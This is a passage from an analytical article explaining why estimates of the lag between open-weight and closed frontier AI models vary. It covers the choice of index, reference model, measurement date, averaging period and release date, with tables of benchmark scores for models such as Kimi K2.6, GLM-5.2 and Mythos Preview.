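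Developers also choose how to measure their models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were two months and 19 days old, respectively. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

The indices differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it grew by more than a month on Artificial Analysis' index and shrank by about two months on the other two indices. GLM-5.2 came out 53 days after V4 Pro, so to keep the lag constant it had to match a closed model released 53 days later than the one V4 Pro matched. On Artificial Analysis' index, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than V4 Pro, which moved the match from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4, released only 16 days later. On Epoch's index, it scored 2.8 points higher, which moved the match from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, released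 103 days later. A trend based on two launches therefore depends mostly on the time between closed releases.

### One table of scores, four lags

Even with the scores held fixed, the estimated lag depends on which closed model it is counted from. In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6 has 151.60 points and a release date of 20 April 2026. No closed model has exactly that score, and at least four would be reasonable starting points.

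| Closed model | Why count from it | Score | Release | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | First model at about this level | 150.00 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | Last record that K2.6 beat | 150.21 | 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | First model above K2.6 | 153.45 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closest score of any closed model | 150.94 | 17 December 2025 | 4.1 months |

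The last row is the weakest, because Gemini 3 Flash was a small, cheap model and not at the frontier when it came out. Epoch's trend line through the frontier gives a fifth estimate of 7.6 months, because it reaches K2.6's September score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025.

Matching both K2.6 and V4 Pro to GPT-5 also removes the difference of more than three months between their lags. This is fairer, because the two models' scores are less than two points apart.

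The choice of which record to count from matters this much for K2.6 because its score falls in a stretch where the closed frontier hardly moved. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.2 points, so more than three months passed before a clearly better model arrived. The record models just above and below Kimi K3's score came out four weeks apart, so its lag changes less. scaling01 puts it at 4.4 months counting from the record above and 5.3 months counting from the record below.

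Switching between the record above and the record below changes a lag by the time between the two releases. From September 2024 to June 2026, new records on Epoch's index came every 53 days on average, so the usual effect is a little under two months.

Refitting the index can have the same effect as changing the rule. In May, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 points, just below GPT-5, so its lag at release was estimated at 8.0 months. By September its score had been revised up by 0.91 points to 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which cut the estimated lag by 3.4 months to 4.6 months.

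V4 Pro's estimated lag is the same on Epoch's scores whether it is measured from the closest record or from the first model above V4 Pro, because GPT-5 is both. The choice matters on Artificial Analysis' index, where George Cameron's match with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gives about twice yaroslavvb's 2.2 months. Cameron's comparison is a natural one, because V4 Pro was only one point ahead of GPT-5.2 on version 4.0 of the index.

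If we match models this way on both indices, as CAISI does, the difference between the Artificial Analysis and CAISI estimates shrinks from about six months to three or four. The remaining difference comes from the tests each index uses.

### Launch day, five months or three years

The lag keeps growing between releases from the trailing group, so the estimate depends on the day it is measured. The next table shows the open-weight frontier over the period of Epoch's May estimate. It uses the May scores and counts the lag from the first closed model that scored above the best open-weight model.

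| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5 months | 7.7 points |
| 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4 months | 7.7 points |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 months | 6.0 points |
| 19 April | GLM-5.1 | 8.4 months | 7.8 points |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 months | 6.1 points |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 6.3 months | 7.8 points |

The score gap between the two frontiers was the same on 1 January and 28 May, but the lag was more than two months shorter on 28 May. The launch of Kimi K2.5 cut the lag by 3.7 months overnight, and the launch of K2.6 cut it by 3.4 months. When GLM-5.1 became the best open-weight model on 7 April, the score gap narrowed by 1.7 points but the lag did not change, because GLM-5.1 still scored just below GPT-5.

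Measuring only on the launch days of the two Kimi models gives a lag of five to six months, while the average over all 148 days is 7.0 months. Epoch reports six months under its stricter rule, so its data must differ slightly from this reconstruction. The daily average is higher because a model falls further behind after launch. If it remains the leader of its group for 80 days, its average lag over that period is 40 days longer than its lag at launch.

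yaroslavvb's figures are all launch-day figures. V4 Pro's 2.2 months had grown to 3.9 by 15 June, the day before GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2's 3.4 months was therefore a small improvement on the day, even though it looks like a setback next to V4 Pro's launch figure. The claim that Kimi K3 had brought the gap down to "a matter of weeks" rested on launch-week scores as well. K3 was 1.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index at launch. By 1 September the same count gives 2.8 months, and the only open-weight rival to have reached K3's level, GLM-5.3, had merely tied with it.

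Longer averages include periods when the lag was very different. With Epoch's September scores and the same count, the Chinese lag averages 7.3 months from May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came out, to the end of 2025, but 4.9 months over 2025 alone. Starting the average eight months later lowers the estimate by about a third.

Most of the difference comes from GPT-4. Mantell and Stewart note that it led Epoch's index for about a year, while no model since has led for much more than three months. When Claude 3 Opus replaced it in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V2 scored 1.6 points below GPT-4, so it counted as 14 months behind. If it had scored 1.7 points more, its lag would have been measured from Claude 3 Opus and would have been just over two months.

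Epoch AI's seven-month average for China includes that episode, so it summarizes the whole period fairly but is a poor estimate of the gap at the end of 2025 or today.

A gap measured in points doesn't grow each day as a gap in months does, but converting it into months requires a rate of progress. An 8-point gap on Epoch's index is about seven months at the recent rate and 16 at the rate before reasoning models. Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap has no conversion into months.

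Point gaps are also misleading when the two scores come from different dates. Kimi K3 had 57 points on Artificial Analysis' index in July. By the time GLM-5.3 had a score, K3 was at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the closed leader, Claude Opus 5, was at 63. Comparing K3's launch score with Opus 5's 63 would give a gap of 6 points instead of 3.

### Which models count, and from when

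Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent model that some gap estimates include and others leave out. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. It has no score in Epoch's general index. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but its July report includes Mythos Preview in its results.

scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for it by converting Anthropic's internal version of the index. On the May scores, that would have widened the gap between the frontiers by about three points when Anthropic announced the model, and by less than two once GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April.

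As scaling01 points out, counting Mythos Preview would not have changed Kimi K3's lag in months. K3 scored well below 161, and GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score a month before the announcement. A stronger leader lengthens the lag only if it was the first to pass the trailing model's score.

Dating Mythos Preview from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff could already use some version of it, would lengthen K3's lag from 4.4 months to 4.7. Using internal dates for every model would lengthen the lag further, since OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.4 Pro in-house before its release, but would shorten it by however long Moonshot had K3 before announcing it. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI first had GPT-5.4 Pro.

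Estimates of how unusual Mythos Preview was vary widely. Epoch AI put it seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?*, by pointestimate, found it at most a few weeks ahead in cybersecurity and a month or two ahead on many high-quality benchmarks. It also found that GPT-5.5 was essentially tied with Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, which is more useful for estimating the lag. If GPT-5.5, a public model, reached the same level 16 days later, leaving out the restricted Mythos Preview shortens a lag by about half a month at most.

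ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser, is an exception. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's own score for the model, 54.4 per cent. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Claude Opus 4.8 38. If Mythos Preview counts, a closed model had passed GLM-5.3's score by 7 April, 4.7 months before Z.ai published the weights. If only public models count, the first to score higher was probably Claude Fable 5, in June, and the lag is 2.6 months. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, but their results for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart.

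Stronger models that no outsider has heard of could have a larger effect. Unreleased American models would lengthen the lag and unreleased Chinese ones would shorten it, but nobody can quantify either effect.

An index may also omit models that have too few scores. This makes the lag look shorter if the missing model is a leader and longer if it is a trailing one. If Epoch's May table had lacked Kimi K2.6 as well as V4 Pro, the lag on 28 May would have been 9.7 months instead of 6.3. Omitting just one leading model, GPT-5.4 Pro, would shorten Kimi K3's lag by up to 1.6 months.

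The estimate sometimes depends on which release date is used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on 28 August, according to Cornelißen. A comparison of countries can reasonably use the announcement date, but a comparison of open-weight and closed models should use the date the weights appeared, because nobody could download the model before then. Using the later date makes the lag half a month longer.

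A two-week difference matters little unless the lag is short. Kimi K3's lag on Artificial Analysis' index grows from 1.2 months to 1.6 when counted from 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised the model's weights.

All these figures are backward-looking. scaling01 also used trend lines to forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level, and got March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That is about twice the backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for the same model launch. The forecast ranges from under nine months to more than 14, and it used a provisional score for K3 that turned out to be nearly two points too low. The corrected score would make the forecast date earlier.

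### The choices side by side

The effects in this table overlap, so adding them up would count some of them twice.

| Choice | Effect on the estimate | Published claim it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests included | V4 Pro: 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis' index, 8 to 8.5 on CAISI's and Epoch's. GLM-5.2: 3.4 against 6 to 7 | yaroslavvb's two to three and a half months against CAISI's eight |
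| Closed model to count from | Kimi K2.6: 5.0 months from the first model above it, 8.4 from GPT-5. The usual effect is just under two months | George Cameron's "three to nine months" |
| Catch-up rule | Requiring a higher score, instead of a win in 5% of samples, adds two months | Epoch AI's four months for open-weight models |
| Day of measurement | Early 2026: 5.0 months at the lowest, 7.0 on average, 9.4 at the peak | "A matter of weeks" for Kimi K3 |
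| Period averaged | Chinese lag: 7.3 months from May 2024 to the end of 2025, 4.9 in 2025 alone | Epoch AI's seven months for China |
| Unit | In March 2026, 39 Arena points were 2.7 per cent, 56 per cent of votes or three to four months | Stanford's "effectively closed" |
| Restricted and unreleased models | Including Mythos Preview adds nothing to Kimi K3's general lag, but about two months to GLM-5.3's on ExploitBench. The effect of unknown models is unmeasured | Epoch AI's warning that four months may be too low |
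| Models without enough scores | A missing leader shortens the lag (Kimi K3: by up to 1.6 months). A missing trailing model lengthens it (May 2026: by 3.4 months if K2.6 had no score) | Kimi K3's 4.4 months on Epoch's index |
| Announcement or weights | Counting from the weights adds 0.4 months for Kimi K3 and 0.5 for GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3's five weeks on Artificial Analysis' index |
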